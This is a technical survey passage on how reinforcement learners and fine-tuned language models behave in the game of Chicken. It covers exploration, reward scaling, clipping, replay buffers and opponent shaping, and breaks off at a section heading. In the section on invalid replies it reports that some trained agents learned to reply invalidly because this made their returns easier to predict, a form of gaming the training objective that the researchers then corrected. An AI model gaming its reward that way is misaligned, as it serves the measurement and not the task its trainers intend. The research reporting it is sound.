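In *Classes of Multiagent Q-learning Dynamics with ε-greedy Exploration*, Wunder, Littman and Babes (2010) analysed idealised Q-learners with infinitely small learning steps. Their version of Chicken had payoffs 15, 1, 20, 0, and ε was fixed at 0.1. Depending on the starting Q-values, either the pair settled on one player yielding or both players kept changing their preferred action indefinitely. A Q-learner switches abruptly when one action's estimate overtakes the other's. The abandoned action then gets few updates, so its estimate can remain high long after the action has stopped being a good reply.

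The cycling pairs averaged at least 5.7, more than the 3.3 they would earn at the mixed equilibrium. If both players averaged exactly 5.7, they crashed in between 46% and 62% of rounds. That is below the 69% crash rate at the mixed equilibrium, where players with these payoffs go straight five times out of six.

Wunder and colleagues also found that when learners of this kind fail to reach an equilibrium, the time they spend cooperating is proportional to 1/ε. With less exploration, each player takes longer to notice that it could exploit the other. This supports the estimate above that lowering ε restores the incentive to go straight long before the agents act on it.

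Softmax (or Boltzmann) exploration varies the amount of noise with the Q-values. The agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/temperature), so it seldom tries an action that looks much worse. Only the size of the temperature relative to the payoffs matters. *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (Kianercy and Galstyan, 2011) showed that two such learners always converge to a rest point. At low temperatures, Hawk–Dove has a rest point near each of its three equilibria, but only the two near the pure equilibria are stable. Above a critical temperature, there is only one rest point, and both players behave alike there.

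Their example has payoffs 0, −1, 1, −3. Solving their equations for these payoffs puts the critical temperature at about 0.73 and gives the following crash rates, with exploration on:

| Temperature | Chance of going straight | Crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 98% and 0.04% | 0.04% |
| 0.5 | 85% and 4% | 3.6% |
| 0.73 | 42% each | 17% |
| 1 | 43% each | 18% |
| Very high | 50% each | 25% |

At the mixed equilibrium of this game, players crash in 11% of rounds, so learners above the critical temperature crash more often than equilibrium players. An evaluation without exploration would not reveal these crashes. At a temperature of 1, both agents have a slightly higher Q-value for swerving, so if they always chose the action with the higher Q-value, they would swerve in every round and never crash.

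An entropy bonus, which rewards agents for keeping their choices random, has a similar effect in policy gradient methods. In *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) derived equations for actor–critic agents, which learn a policy and value estimates side by side. In a game without changing states, these agents come to rest at the same points as softmax learners, with the strength of the bonus in place of the temperature. The table above therefore applies to them too if their value estimates adapt much faster than their policies, as Geng and colleagues assume. They tested their agents on Matching Pennies and a form of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a moderate bonus led agents to cooperate from any starting point, because cooperating also improved the environment.

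Raising the temperature for a while and then lowering it can change which equilibrium a pair reaches. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (2020) tested such schedules in games where players want to match each other's action. In two of the three games, the players ended at the same equilibrium wherever they started. In Chicken, neither pure equilibrium has an advantage. Raising the temperature above the critical value would erase what the pair had learned about who yields, and chance would decide it again as the temperature fell.

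Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2025) studied deep Q-networks with softmax exploration in *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In Chicken with payoffs 2, 0, 4, −1, they observed a "drift toward defection", meaning toward going straight. This is expected early in training, since going straight against a random partner averages 1.5 and swerving averages 1. It is unclear from their description whether both agents ended up going straight or only one did.

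With these payoffs, ordinary softmax learners with a temperature above 0.73 would each go straight in 50% to 58% of rounds and crash in 25% to 34%. At lower temperatures, one of them would mostly yield. A DQN adds noise from its network and its training samples, so it may not follow this prediction closely. Rudd-Jones and colleagues also varied the final ε in ε-greedy training, but they discuss the effect only for Matching Pennies.

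Exploration matters less when agents can see who is likely to swerve. In *Emergence of anti-coordinated patterns in snowdrift game by reinforcement learning*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024) placed 10,000 tabular Q-learners on a grid, where each played its neighbours. The game was Snowdrift, another name for Chicken, with payoffs 1, 1 − b, 1 + b and 0, so the straight threshold equals b. Each agent could see how many of its neighbours had swerved in the previous round, and ε stayed at 0.01.

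On a square grid, where each agent has four neighbours, large areas settled into a checkerboard, with every agent doing the opposite of its neighbours. Inside these areas, only exploration causes crashes, in about 0.5% of pairings. On a triangular grid, at least two of any three mutual neighbours must make the same choice. At low b, Ding and colleagues found two swerving agents for each one going straight, a pattern in which no two neighbours need to crash. At high b, the ratio reversed. If every triangle then contains one agent that swerves and two that go straight, a third of all pairings crash in every round, even without exploration.

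## Reward scale and simultaneous learning

The crash payoff determines the straight threshold, and so which action is better. In most learning methods it also determines how far an agent's policy moves after each experience, so a more severe crash changes how two learners' policies develop during training as well as which equilibria they might reach. None of the experiments described so far varied the crash payoff while holding everything else fixed. Much of this section therefore relies on calculation, and the measured results come mostly from other games.

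### The first update

Take two naive learners that go straight with probabilities p and q. With payoffs 0, −1, 1 and −100, the general formula for the policy gradient reduces to

p(1 − p)(1 − 100q)

for the first player's log-odds. If both start at 50%, this is −12.25 for each, as in the LOLA calculation. With a crash payoff of −10 or −5, the 100 in the formula becomes 10 or 5. The table shows one update at a learning rate of 1, the rate that Lu and colleagues used.

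| Crash payoff | Straight threshold | Gradient at 50% each | Chance of going straight after one update | Crash rate after one update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 20% | −0.375 | 41% | 17% |
| −10 | 10% | −1 | 27% | 7% |
| −100 | 1% | −12.25 | 0.0005% | Almost 0 |

With the two milder payoffs, the players approach the threshold gradually. At a payoff of −10, both go straight about 12% of the time after ten updates. Once they are near the mixed equilibrium, any slight difference between their policies doubles about every nine updates until one goes straight and the other yields.

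At −100, a single update takes both players far below the 1% threshold. Each would then do better by going straight, but the gradient is only about 0.000005, so they would need roughly 209,000 more updates to get back near the threshold. Lu and colleagues stopped after 100 updates. The players never crash in that time, but they haven't reached an equilibrium. They both keep swerving because the first step was so large. With a learning rate of 0.01, that step would be −0.12 and the players would approach the threshold from above.

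Some of Lu and colleagues' random starting policies should lead to one player yielding instead of both swerving. If one player starts with a 27% chance of going straight and the other with a 73% chance, the second gets a smaller push toward swerving because its partner is less likely to go straight. The second player's chance of going straight drops to 1.6%, while its partner's drops to almost zero. The second player's chance then climbs to about 96% by the hundredth update. The published average reward of 0.0 for naive pairs fits both outcomes, since the pair's total reward is the same whether one player swerves or both do.

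### Near-certain crashes

The factor p(1 − p) also slows learning when both players are almost certain to go straight, which is when fast learning matters most. Suppose both go straight 99.9% of the time. With a crash payoff of −100, they need 13 updates before they swerve more than half the time. With −10 they need about 115, and with −5 about 260. A larger penalty helps, but making it ten times as large only offsets a policy that is ten times closer to certainty. If both go straight 99.9999% of the time, they need about 10,000 updates even with a payoff of −100.

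The LOLA pair that jumped to log-odds of 67 would need about 10²⁷ updates to leave the crash, even if both agents then switched to naive learning. In practice they would never leave, because single-precision arithmetic rounds a probability to exactly 1 once the log-odds pass about 17, which makes the gradient exactly zero.

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives the general form of the gradient as an action's probability times its advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average. It cites a proof that a learner following this gradient eventually finds the best policy if its environment stays fixed. In theory, then, a learner that keeps crashing against a partner that never changes would eventually stop, though this may take a long time.

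Many agents that learn from sampled rounds subtract their expected return from each reward before updating. An agent that almost always crashes soon expects −100, so another crash barely changes its policy. It learns mainly from the rare rounds when it swerves and gets −1, which is 99 better than expected. It is therefore likely to crash for a long time and then stop suddenly.

Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, measured the effect of this factor in Matching Pennies, where one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. The opponent played heads for the first 40% of rounds and tails for the rest. The researchers compared a policy gradient learner with Hedge, an older rule that adds up what each action would have earned and favours the action with the higher total. Hedge's regret, its shortfall against the best single action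 in hindsight, stayed nearly constant however long the game lasted. The policy gradient learner's regret grew with the length of the game, and in direct proportion to it when they added a useless third action.

Hennes and colleagues' remedy, NeuRD, leaves out the multiplication by the action's probability. In Chicken with a crash payoff of −100, the log-odds would change by 1 − 100q per update, whatever p is. Two players stuck at log-odds of 67 would drop to −32 in one update and stop crashing. After about 30 more updates, they would be back near the threshold. They tested NeuRD on poker and other zero-sum games, so its crash rate in Chicken is still a prediction.

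### Acting on old information

Each player's best action depends on what the other does, so it can change as the other learns. Researchers call this non-stationarity. Letcher and colleagues give a simple example in which one player controls x and wants the product xy to be small, while the other controls y and wants it to be large. The point where x and y are both zero is an equilibrium, but simultaneous gradient steps move the players further from it at any learning rate.

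The danger in Chicken is that both players respond to the same information in the same way. Suppose each player records the other's last 100 moves, which are all swerves at first, and goes straight if at most 10% of them were straight. This rule is correct for payoffs 0, −1, 1 and −10 if the other player's habits don't change.

| Rounds | Share of straight moves on record | Both players' choice | Result |
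|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 11 | 0% to 10% | Straight | 11 crashes |
| 12 to 101 | 11% | Swerve | No crashes |
| 102 to 112 | 10% | Straight | 11 crashes |

The pattern then repeats, and the players crash in 10.9% of rounds, compared with 1% at the mixed equilibrium. Each player's record of past rounds is accurate, but it predicts the next round poorly because the other player is about to make the same change.

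A longer record makes the runs of crashes longer but doesn't prevent them. With 1,000 moves on record, the players crash 101 times in a row and then swerve for 900 rounds. If the crash payoff is −100 and the threshold is 1%, they crash in 1.1% of rounds, about 110 times the equilibrium rate. In both cases, each player loses about 1 per round, the same as if it had always yielded.

Unequal learning speeds break this pattern. If one player remembers 100 moves and the other 1,000, both go straight for 11 rounds. Those rounds then make up 11% of the first player's memory, so it yields. They make up only 1.1% of the second player's memory, so it keeps going straight, and the two never crash again.

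The same thing happens with policy gradients. Say both players start with a 50% chance of going straight and a crash payoff of −100, but one has a learning rate of 1 and the other 0.1. After one update, the fast learner almost never goes straight, while the slow learner still does so 23% of the time. After 100 updates, the slow learner goes straight about 73% of the time and the fast one still yields. *Convergence Analysis of Gradient-Based Learning with Non-Uniform Learning Rates* (2019) also concludes from its examples that the slower learner seems to benefit. *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, describes proofs that different learning rates stop independent Q-learners from cycling in several kinds of game, but it does not list Chicken among them.

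### When larger payoffs cause oscillation

*Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017) proved that such cycles can last forever. It studied two players who each choose one of two routes and travel more slowly if they choose the same one. The players learn by multiplicative weights, which in its exponential form is the same rule as Hedge. With a large fixed learning rate, both can keep switching to the same route at the same time.

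Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2018), in *Family of chaotic maps from game theory*, worked out when this happens. Their equations fit Chicken exactly if b is the straight threshold and

a = learning rate × ((T − R) + (S − P)).

Learning rate and payoff size matter only through their product, so multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by ten. If both players start with the same policy, the mixed equilibrium becomes unstable when a exceeds 2/(b(1 − b)).

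With the payoffs 3, 1, 4 and 0 from the opponent-shaping tournament, the threshold is one half, so the limit on a is 8. At a learning rate of 1, a is 2, each player settles on going straight 50% of the time, and they crash in 25% of rounds. Multiplying the payoffs by ten does not change the equilibria, but it raises a to 20, which is above the limit. The players then switch together between a 99.3% and a 0.7% chance of going straight, and crash in about 49% of rounds.

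Each learner still goes straight half of the time over the long run. Chotibut and colleagues proved that this average equals the threshold even when the behaviour is chaotic. The crash rate of two identical policies is the threshold squared plus the variance of their probability of going straight, so the extra crashes cannot be inferred from the average frequency of going straight.

The oscillation requires identical policies. Chotibut and colleagues also proved that if the players' starting policies differ at all, one ends up always going straight and the other always swerving. An excessive reward scale could therefore do lasting damage in policy self-play, where such a difference can never develop.

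The same group found a similar pattern in large populations. *The route to chaos in routing games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) models many commuters who choose between two roads. Traffic becomes unstable once there are enough commuters, however small the learning rate, because costs grow with the number of commuters. The average traffic on each road still matches the equilibrium, but the average cost can be twice the equilibrium cost.

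Palaiopanos and colleagues also found a remedy, a linear version of the rule that converges in every game of this type. It multiplies each probability by 1 − (learning rate × cost), which must stay positive. With payoffs of 0, −1, 1 and −100, converted to costs from 0 to 101, the learning rate must be below about 1%, so the crash payoff slows everything else the agent learns.

### Replay buffers

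A deep Q-network trains on stored rounds, called its replay buffer, which can make going straight in Chicken look more or less dangerous than it is. Rounds from early training, when the partner was still choosing at random, exaggerate the danger and may keep both players swerving. If the stored rounds come from a period of mutual swerving, they understate the danger and may lead both players to go straight, as in the example with records of 100 moves.

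*Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues, 2017) tested two corrections. The first weights each stored round by the probability of the other agents' actions under their current policies, divided by the probability when the round was stored. If a partner's chance of going straight had fallen from 50% to 1% since a crash was stored, that crash would count 2% as much as a new one. The second adds a "fingerprint" to each observation, made up of the training iteration and the exploration rate at the time, so that the network can tell old data from new.

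The experiments used teams of three and five soldiers in the video game StarCraft. Agents with an ordinary buffer did better than agents with none, even though much of the buffer's data was out of date. Fingerprints improved results greatly for networks without memory, while the weights helped only slightly. Networks with memory gained less from either, because they could partly infer the stage of training from what they observed. All the soldiers shared one reward, so these results can't show how old data affects a contest over who yields.

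*Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) changed the payoffs of Rock-Paper-Scissors every 3,000 iterations. Hedge adapted slowly after each change because its running totals still reflected the old game. A naive learner in Chicken has a similar problem when it meets a new partner. If it wins against a yielding partner for 3,000 updates and then faces one that never yields, it needs about 30 more updates to back down when the crash penalty is 100, about 330 when it is 10, and about 750 when it is 5.

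### Experiments in games with several equilibria

In *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves* (2025), two deep Q-learners had to reach their targets and received a large penalty for colliding. They settled into unequal roles although their positions were symmetric. Whichever agent happened to find its target first learned to head straight for it, and the other learned to go around. Hutter found that small differences in starting policies decided which of two naive learners yielded. Both results are consistent with the theory that any difference between separate learners tends to grow.

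*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) tested agents on a version of Stag Hunt played on a 9 × 9 grid. In this game two players do best if both hunt the stag, but hunting hare is safer for a player who doubts the other. Less risk-averse agents learned to hunt stag together and earned a team return of about 60, while the most risk-averse agents hunted hare and earned about 20. When the experimenters disturbed the partner's behaviour, the stag hunters lost a much larger share of their return than the hare hunters did.

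The stag hunters would score higher in every case if training scores were measured with the usual partner. This lesson applies only partly to Chicken, because a player's caution in Stag Hunt reduces the team's reward, whereas a cautious player in Chicken mainly gives up reward to its partner.

### Clipping removes the crash penalty

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), which introduced the deep Q-network, replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training so that one learning rate would suit all the games. The paper acknowledges that the agent could then no longer tell large rewards from small ones.

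Clipping changes the payoffs 0, −1, 1 and −100 to 0, −1, 1 and −1. A crash now costs the same as yielding. Going straight is better against a player that swerves and equally good against one that goes straight, so it is never the worse choice. The gradient becomes

p(1 − p)(1 − q),

which is always positive. Two naive learners that start at 50% each go straight about 92% of the time after 100 updates, and crash in about 84% of rounds. Their training logs would show an average reward of about −0.84, while the real loss is about 84 per round.

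The effect of clipping depends on where zero lies. Garcia Segura and colleagues used payoffs 2, 1, 3 and −5, which clipping would turn into 1, 1, 1 and −1. Swerving would then never be the worse choice. Subtracting 2 from every payoff gives 0, −1, 1 and −7, which is the same game to a rational player, but clipping would now favour going straight. (Garcia Segura and colleagues trained language models and did not clip their payoffs this way.)

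*Return-based Scaling* (2021) attributes the success of clipping on Atari to the design of the games, many of which reward a player for collecting as many points as possible, whatever their size. In Chicken with a severe crash, by contrast, the size of one rare penalty determines which action is better.

### Rescaling

Dividing every reward by the same number shrinks the updates without changing which action is better. If an experimenter divides payoffs by the standard deviation they have when both players choose at random, the divisor is about 2.3 with a crash payoff of −5, 4.4 with −10, and 43 with −100. When both players start at 50%, the first gradients are then −0.16, −0.23 and −0.28, instead of −0.375, −1 and −12.25. The −100 pair would no longer jump to near-certain swerving in one step. However, that pair's gain from going straight against a swerving player also shrinks, from 1 to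 0.02, so each agent learns about it slowly until crashes become rare and the standard deviation falls.

PopArt, introduced in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016), automates this adjustment. It tracks the mean and standard deviation of the returns a network is trained to predict, and uses them to normalize the training targets. Each time these statistics change, PopArt adjusts the last layer so the network's unnormalized predictions stay the same. Across 57 Atari games, the typical size of the gradient varied by a factor of more than a million without clipping, almost 10,000 with clipping, and less than 100 with PopArt.

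*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained one agent on all 57 games. With PopArt, its median score was 110% of human level with clipped rewards and 101% with unclipped ones. Without PopArt, it was about 60% with clipping and close to 0% without. PopArt's rescaling therefore made it practical to train on unclipped rewards, at least for a single player.

Later Atari agents mostly replaced PopArt with target compression, according to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021). This method squashes large values instead of dividing everything by one number, which preserves the order of the payoffs but makes a severe crash look milder. With the usual square-root formula, an agent that averages squashed payoffs would go straight unless its partner's chance of going straight exceeded 4% to 5%, although the correct threshold is 1%.

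### Reward scale as temperature

For a softmax learner, multiplying all rewards by k multiplies the Q-values by k, which has the same effect as dividing the temperature by k. In Kianercy and Galstyan's example, doubling the payoffs at a temperature of 1 therefore cuts the crash rate from 18% to 3.6%, just as halving the temperature does.

Making only the crash payoff worse also raises the critical temperature, above which both players end up behaving alike. Solving Kianercy and Galstyan's equations gives a critical temperature of about 1.1 for a crash payoff of −5, 2.0 for −10 and 17.5 for −100. At a temperature of 1.5, a pair would crash in about 13% of rounds with a payoff of −5, 2% with −10, and almost never with −100.

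The same scaling affects other methods differently. With an ordinary policy gradient, larger rewards act like a higher learning rate. If the agent earns an entropy bonus, larger rewards make the bonus matter less. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) rescaled its learned rewards to a standard deviation of 0.05 and noted that adjusting the learning rate and the entropy bonus would have been equivalent. A tabular Q-learner with ε-greedy exploration only compares its Q-values, so multiplying all rewards and initial Q-values by the same positive factor doesn't change its choices.

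Recent research on payoff size has not tested these predictions directly. *Evolution of noisy learning in games* (2025) comes closest. It varied how strongly players respond to payoff differences in Snowdrift, which works like varying the reward scale separately for each player. A player did better with high sensitivity when the opponent's was low, and with low sensitivity when the opponent's was high. Choosing a scale was therefore a game of the same general type as Chicken, in which each player does better by differing from the other.

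*The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* varied the payoffs across the whole family of Chicken games and calculated when players should obey a signal. The stronger the temptation to go straight, the less cooperation a signal could sustain. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) multiplied payoffs by factors spanning five orders of magnitude, but it tested language models in the Prisoner's Dilemma. None of the three measured how often deep reinforcement learners crashed when trained on Chicken with different crash payoffs.

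## Language models trained to play Chicken

The learners in the previous sections start with arbitrary policies and no information about the game. A language model starts with tendencies from the text it was trained on, and reinforcement learning then changes them. The crash rate at the start of reinforcement learning therefore depends on details such as which letters stand for the two actions.

### ShapeLLM and its opponents

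Garcia Segura and colleagues trained gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model that follows written instructions. In each round, a short prompt lists two actions, S and G, and the payoffs 2, 1, 3 and −5. From the second round on, the prompt also gives both players' previous moves. It doesn't mention cars or explain that S means swerve and G means go straight. The model answers with a single token, the unit of text it reads and writes, so it can't reason in writing before it moves.

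The experimenters used PPO, a policy gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy, and added a penalty for drifting from the original model. A naive learner plays five games of 20 rounds in parallel and then updates its policy.

ShapeLLM, the paper's opponent-shaping method, adapts M-FOS and SHAPER to language models. The shaper plays a naive learner for five games in a row. The naive learner updates after every game, but the shaper updates only after the fifth, to raise its total payoff over all five. The shaper's prompt also includes a running count of each joint outcome, which it can use to detect that its opponent is changing.

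### Crash rates after training

After training, each pair played 100 games of 20 rounds. These payoffs meet the condition for the recovery formula, so the crash rate is (4 − the sum of the two average payoffs) / 14. The table gives the range of crash rates that rounding allows. Some experiments changed the prompt or gave one naive learner extra information, as explained below.

| Pairing | Runs | Average payoffs | Derived crash rate |
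|---|---|---|---|
| Two naive learners | 10 | 2.00 and 2.00 | 0% to 0.07% |
| Shaper and naive learner | 5 | 2.98 and 1.01 | 0% to 0.14% |
| The same, payoffs shown as a table | 5 | 2.99 and 1.01 | 0% to 0.07% |
| The same, actions listed in reverse order | 5 | 2.77 and 1.23 | 0% to 0.07% |
| Naive learner with extra information, and naive learner | 5 | 2.60 and 1.38 | 0.07% to 0.21% |
| The same, different letters for the second player | 5 | 1.00 and 3.00 | 0% to 0.07% |

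In every baseline run, one player ended up yielding. The shaper went straight while its opponent swerved in at least 98% of rounds, as the gap of 1.97 between their payoffs implies. It did equally well in games of 50 and 100 rounds, although it had trained only on games of 20.

Garcia Segura and colleagues sampled each move from the model's own probabilities during evaluation, as in training, so these low crash rates include the players' remaining randomness. The yielding player must therefore have become almost certain to swerve. For comparison, two ε-greedy learners, one of them yielding, would crash in 0.50% of rounds at ε = 0.01.

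No run got stuck crashing. A single stuck run among five would have lowered both players' averages by more than a point, which would be obvious in the table. The paper reports 50 runs in Chicken, including 15 further runs against opponents with other starting policies, and none got stuck. If all 50 were draws from one population, the true share of stuck runs would be below about 6% at 95% confidence. But the experimenters had adjusted the settings to make training stable. With the default settings, outcomes varied widely between shaper runs, so the 6% limit may not hold without this tuning.

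### Replies that are neither S nor G

Only two of the thousands of tokens a language model can produce are moves in this game. Any other reply counts as invalid and earns −6, one point less than a crash. The opponent learns nothing from that round, and neither player's history includes it.

About 1% of actions in the Chicken evaluations were invalid, and the published averages exclude those rounds. This does little harm in a matrix game, but if a vehicle stayed on course when it received no usable command, an invalid reply from the yielding player would cause a crash. If 1% of that player's replies were invalid, the crash rate would be about 1%, roughly seven times the upper limit on the crash rate in the shaper's main experiment.

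The penalty didn't always stop agents from giving invalid replies. With the default settings, some naive learners learned to give many of them, so Garcia Segura and colleagues lowered the learning rate and rescaled the rewards. PPO trains an agent to predict its return as well as to choose moves, and a shaper has to predict returns over five whole games. At first, prediction errors outweighed everything else in a shaper's training. Some shapers also learned to reply invalidly because this made their returns easier to predict, presumably since an agent that always does so gets −6 every round whatever its opponent does. Garcia Segura and colleagues fixed this by giving prediction errors much less weight. A crash payoff of −100 would probably make the problem worse, because a few crashes would change the return so much.

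### How the letters decide who yields

The choice of letters changes the model's starting policy even though the letters have no meaning in the game. Garcia Segura and colleagues tried all 325 pairs of capital letters to find opponents with different starting policies. They chose three pairs that made the untrained model swerve roughly 75%, 50% and 25% of the time, averaged over the first-round prompt and the four possible histories.

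The paper lists the model's chance of swerving after each of these prompts, which is enough to calculate the crash rate over a 20-round game before training. The table shows this rate for two untrained copies that use the same letters and for one untrained copy against a player that always goes straight. The last two columns show what an opponent would earn against the untrained copy by always going straight or always swerving.

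| Letters for swerve and straight | Swerves in first round | Crash rate, two copies | Crash rate against constant straight | Payoff from always straight | Payoff from always swerving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T and K | 61% | 2% | 15% | 1.80 | 1.88 |
| N and M | 41% | 23% | 34% | 0.30 | 1.38 |
| T and F | 24% | 70% | 82% | −3.58 | 1.05 |

Changing the letter for "straight" from K to F raises the same untrained model's crash rate from 2% to 70%. With the letters T and F, copies of the model crash far more often than players choosing by coin toss, partly because a player that has just crashed swerves only 11% of the time in the next round.

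The letters can also determine which player yields after training. In one experiment, the first of two naive learners also saw how often each outcome had occurred so far in the current game. The first player won four of five runs when both players used S and G, but yielded in all five when the second player used N and M instead. The wins with S and G are therefore not clear evidence that the extra information helped.

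The reversal came from the starting policies. When both players had S and G, the first player went straight and the second swerved in 40% of rounds at the start of training. When the second player had N and M instead, the first swerved and the second went straight in 46% of rounds. The small initial lead grew until one player always swerved, as it does with simpler learners.

The 46% also limits how often that pair could have crashed at the start. With N and M, the untrained model goes straight at most 63% of the time after any history. If the second player went straight in at most 63% of rounds, and in 46% of all rounds it went straight while the first player swerved, then both went straight and crashed in at most about 17% of rounds.

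A shaper can overcome a bad start. The shaper averaged 2.99 against the N and M opponent that had beaten the better-informed naive learner, while the opponent averaged 1.01.

### What the shaper's aggression costs during training

Garcia Segura and colleagues report that the shaper becomes much less likely to swerve early in training, which forces its opponent to yield. This must cause extra crashes while the opponent still follows its starting policy. If the shaper immediately switched to always going straight, it would crash in 15%, 34% or 82% of rounds, depending on the opponent's letters.

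Going straight would also earn less than swerving against each of the three untrained opponents. The shaper gains from it only later, once the opponent has learned from crashes to swerve. Like M-FOS, it can make up for the early loss because its total reward covers five games, and the opponent updates four times between them.

The shapers stopped swerving sooner against opponents that were initially more willing to swerve, where going straight lost them few points. Against the most aggressive opponent, T and F, they took longer and ended with 2.95 points instead of 3.00. The opponent got 1.05, so the derived crash rate was at most 0.07%. The shaper lost the 0.05 points by sometimes swerving, mostly in rounds when its opponent also swerved.

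Anyone training agents where crashes do damage would have to count the early crashes. A shaper plays 500 rounds before its first update. That would mean 75 crashes at a crash rate of 15% and 410 at 82%, although the opponent's updates would reduce these numbers.

Too little exploration can prevent both crashes and shaping. When the prompt listed the actions in reverse order, the untrained players both swerved in 99% of rounds. In some runs their policies hardly changed, because neither player went straight often enough to learn that it brought a higher reward. The experimenters added an entropy bonus that faded during training, but one of the five shapers still never learned to go straight, and it and its opponent kept swerving. That run accounts for most of the drop in the shaper's average to 2.77.

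### Trained partners and strangers

All these results come from pairs of agents that trained together. Garcia Segura and colleagues did not match agents from different runs or pair two shapers. The winners of separate runs may have learned to always go straight, and two such agents would crash in every round.

They may not have, because the model's move depends on the previous round. An agent whose partner always yields stops seeing prompts that report a crash. If training left its reply to those prompts unchanged, an agent using N and M would still swerve 61% of the time after a crash. The 28% crash rate calculated earlier for matches between the baseline pairs is instead based on the assumption that every agent keeps to its habit.

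The habit of going straight probably carries over to prompts that follow a crash. These differ by only one letter from prompts in which the opponent swerved, and the same weights produce both replies, so training that makes going straight more likely after one should usually make it more likely after the other. In the 2026 tournament, M-FOS and SHAPER agents that had trained only against naive learners crashed in over 90% of rounds with each other. The ShapeLLM agents also trained against naive learners.

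Five shapers form ten different pairs, so an experimenter could settle the question with the agents from one experiment. The experimenter should count crashes in the first round separately from those in later rounds, because a pair in which one shaper yields after a single crash is much less dangerous than a pair in which neither ever yields.

### Models trained on the Prisoner's Dilemma

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) tested whether what a model learns in one game carries over to others. They used PPO to train gemma-2-2b-it on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with different rewards. One version's reward was its own payoff, another's was only a penalty for defecting against a player who had cooperated in the previous round, and a third's was the sum of both players' payoffs.

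They then tested the models in Chicken with payoffs 2, 1, 4 and 0 against an opponent that moved at random. The paper reports the models' moves but not how often both players went straight. A random opponent moves independently of the model, so if the opponent goes straight half the time, the crash rate is half the rate at which the model goes straight. The table uses this to estimate crash rates for a simplified version of each model's behaviour, and also shows what two copies of the model would do against each other.

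| Reward in training | Simplified behaviour | Crash rate against random play | Crash rate of two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | Always goes straight | 50% | 100% |
| Penalty for exploiting a cooperator | Copies the other's last move | 25% | 25% |
| Sum of both payoffs | Always swerves | 0% | 0% |

The last row is the best supported, because the model trained on the sum of payoffs cooperated almost every time in every game. The first row is less certain. The model trained on its own payoff learned to defect nearly always in the Prisoner's Dilemma when its training partner played tit-for-tat, and Tennant and colleagues say that each model's choices were generally similar across games. In this version of Chicken, going straight is also the better reply to a coin-tosser, who goes straight half the time, below the straight threshold of 2/3. But when two models with this habit meet,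 they crash.

When two copies imitate each other's last move, the outcome depends on how the game starts. The tests began each game with a randomly chosen previous round. If that round was a crash, which happens a quarter of the time, perfect imitators would crash forever. If only one player had gone straight, they would take turns yielding and average 2.5 each, more than the 2 they would get by always swerving. The trained model didn't imitate perfectly. It almost always swerved after its opponent swerved, but it went straight less reliably after its opponent went straight, though it still usually did, so a pair would eventually stop crashing.

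Training also tied the models' choices to the labels. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of the two labels used in training, the selfish model kept choosing the same label and so appeared to cooperate. The models kept their original pattern of choices when given new labels, but reversing both the rows and the columns of the payoff table disrupted it. If the same happened in Chicken, reordering the payoff table could turn a model that always goes straight into one that swerves, or vice versa.

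Varying the payoffs in training makes it less useful for a model to memorise which action is safe in Chicken, because that action will often be wrong. *GIFT* (2026) trains language models on single-round games, including Chicken, and randomly multiplies all the payoffs in a game by −1 or leaves them unchanged. Changing the sign changes which action is better. Payoffs of 0, −1, 1 and −10 become 0, 1, −1 and 10, so both players going straight becomes the best outcome for each. *GIFT* also varies the wording of the prompt and shifts all the payoffs up or down by 100, which doesn't affect which action is better.

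Even when a model reads the payoffs correctly, they don't determine which player should yield. *GIFT* aims for play close to a Nash equilibrium, but in a single round, two copies of a model given equivalent prompts can reach only the mixed equilibrium. The same is true of any policy that both players share without a cue for who should yield.

*Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025) counts how often each joint strategy occurs and pairs fine-tuned players from separate training runs, a kind of test the Chicken experiments lack. In games that required coordination, the fine-tuned models tended to settle consistently on one equilibrium. This helps separately trained players in games where both want to make the same choice. In Chicken, a shared habit prevents crashes only if the habit is to swerve or depends on something that differs between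 the players, such as whose payoff the prompt lists first.

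## Collisions in navigation and driving simulations

A collision rate from a driving simulator is not necessarily a crash rate in Chicken, because vehicles also collide for reasons unrelated to who gives way. The timing of decisions also differs. A player in a matrix game chooses once per round, while going straight on a road takes several seconds, and either driver can still brake for most of that time.

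### When a traffic encounter is Chicken

An encounter is Chicken if each road user prefers to go first, loses a little by giving way, and does worst in a collision. The payoff is T for going first while the other waits, S for waiting and P for colliding. A collision fits this model if either party could have prevented it by giving way and each would have preferred the other to do so. A collision between two cars that reach an unmarked crossing together meets both conditions, but a rear-end collision in a queue does not, because the driver in front could not have prevented it by yielding.

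R, the payoff when both give way, is harder to rank. Two drivers who both stop lose time and still have to settle who goes first, so R may be no higher than S. The game is then not strictly Chicken, but it still has the two equilibria in which only one player yields.

An encounter that looks like Chicken on the screen isn't Chicken if the experimenter's reward function lets an agent wait or collide without losing anything.

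### Two agents crossing a grid

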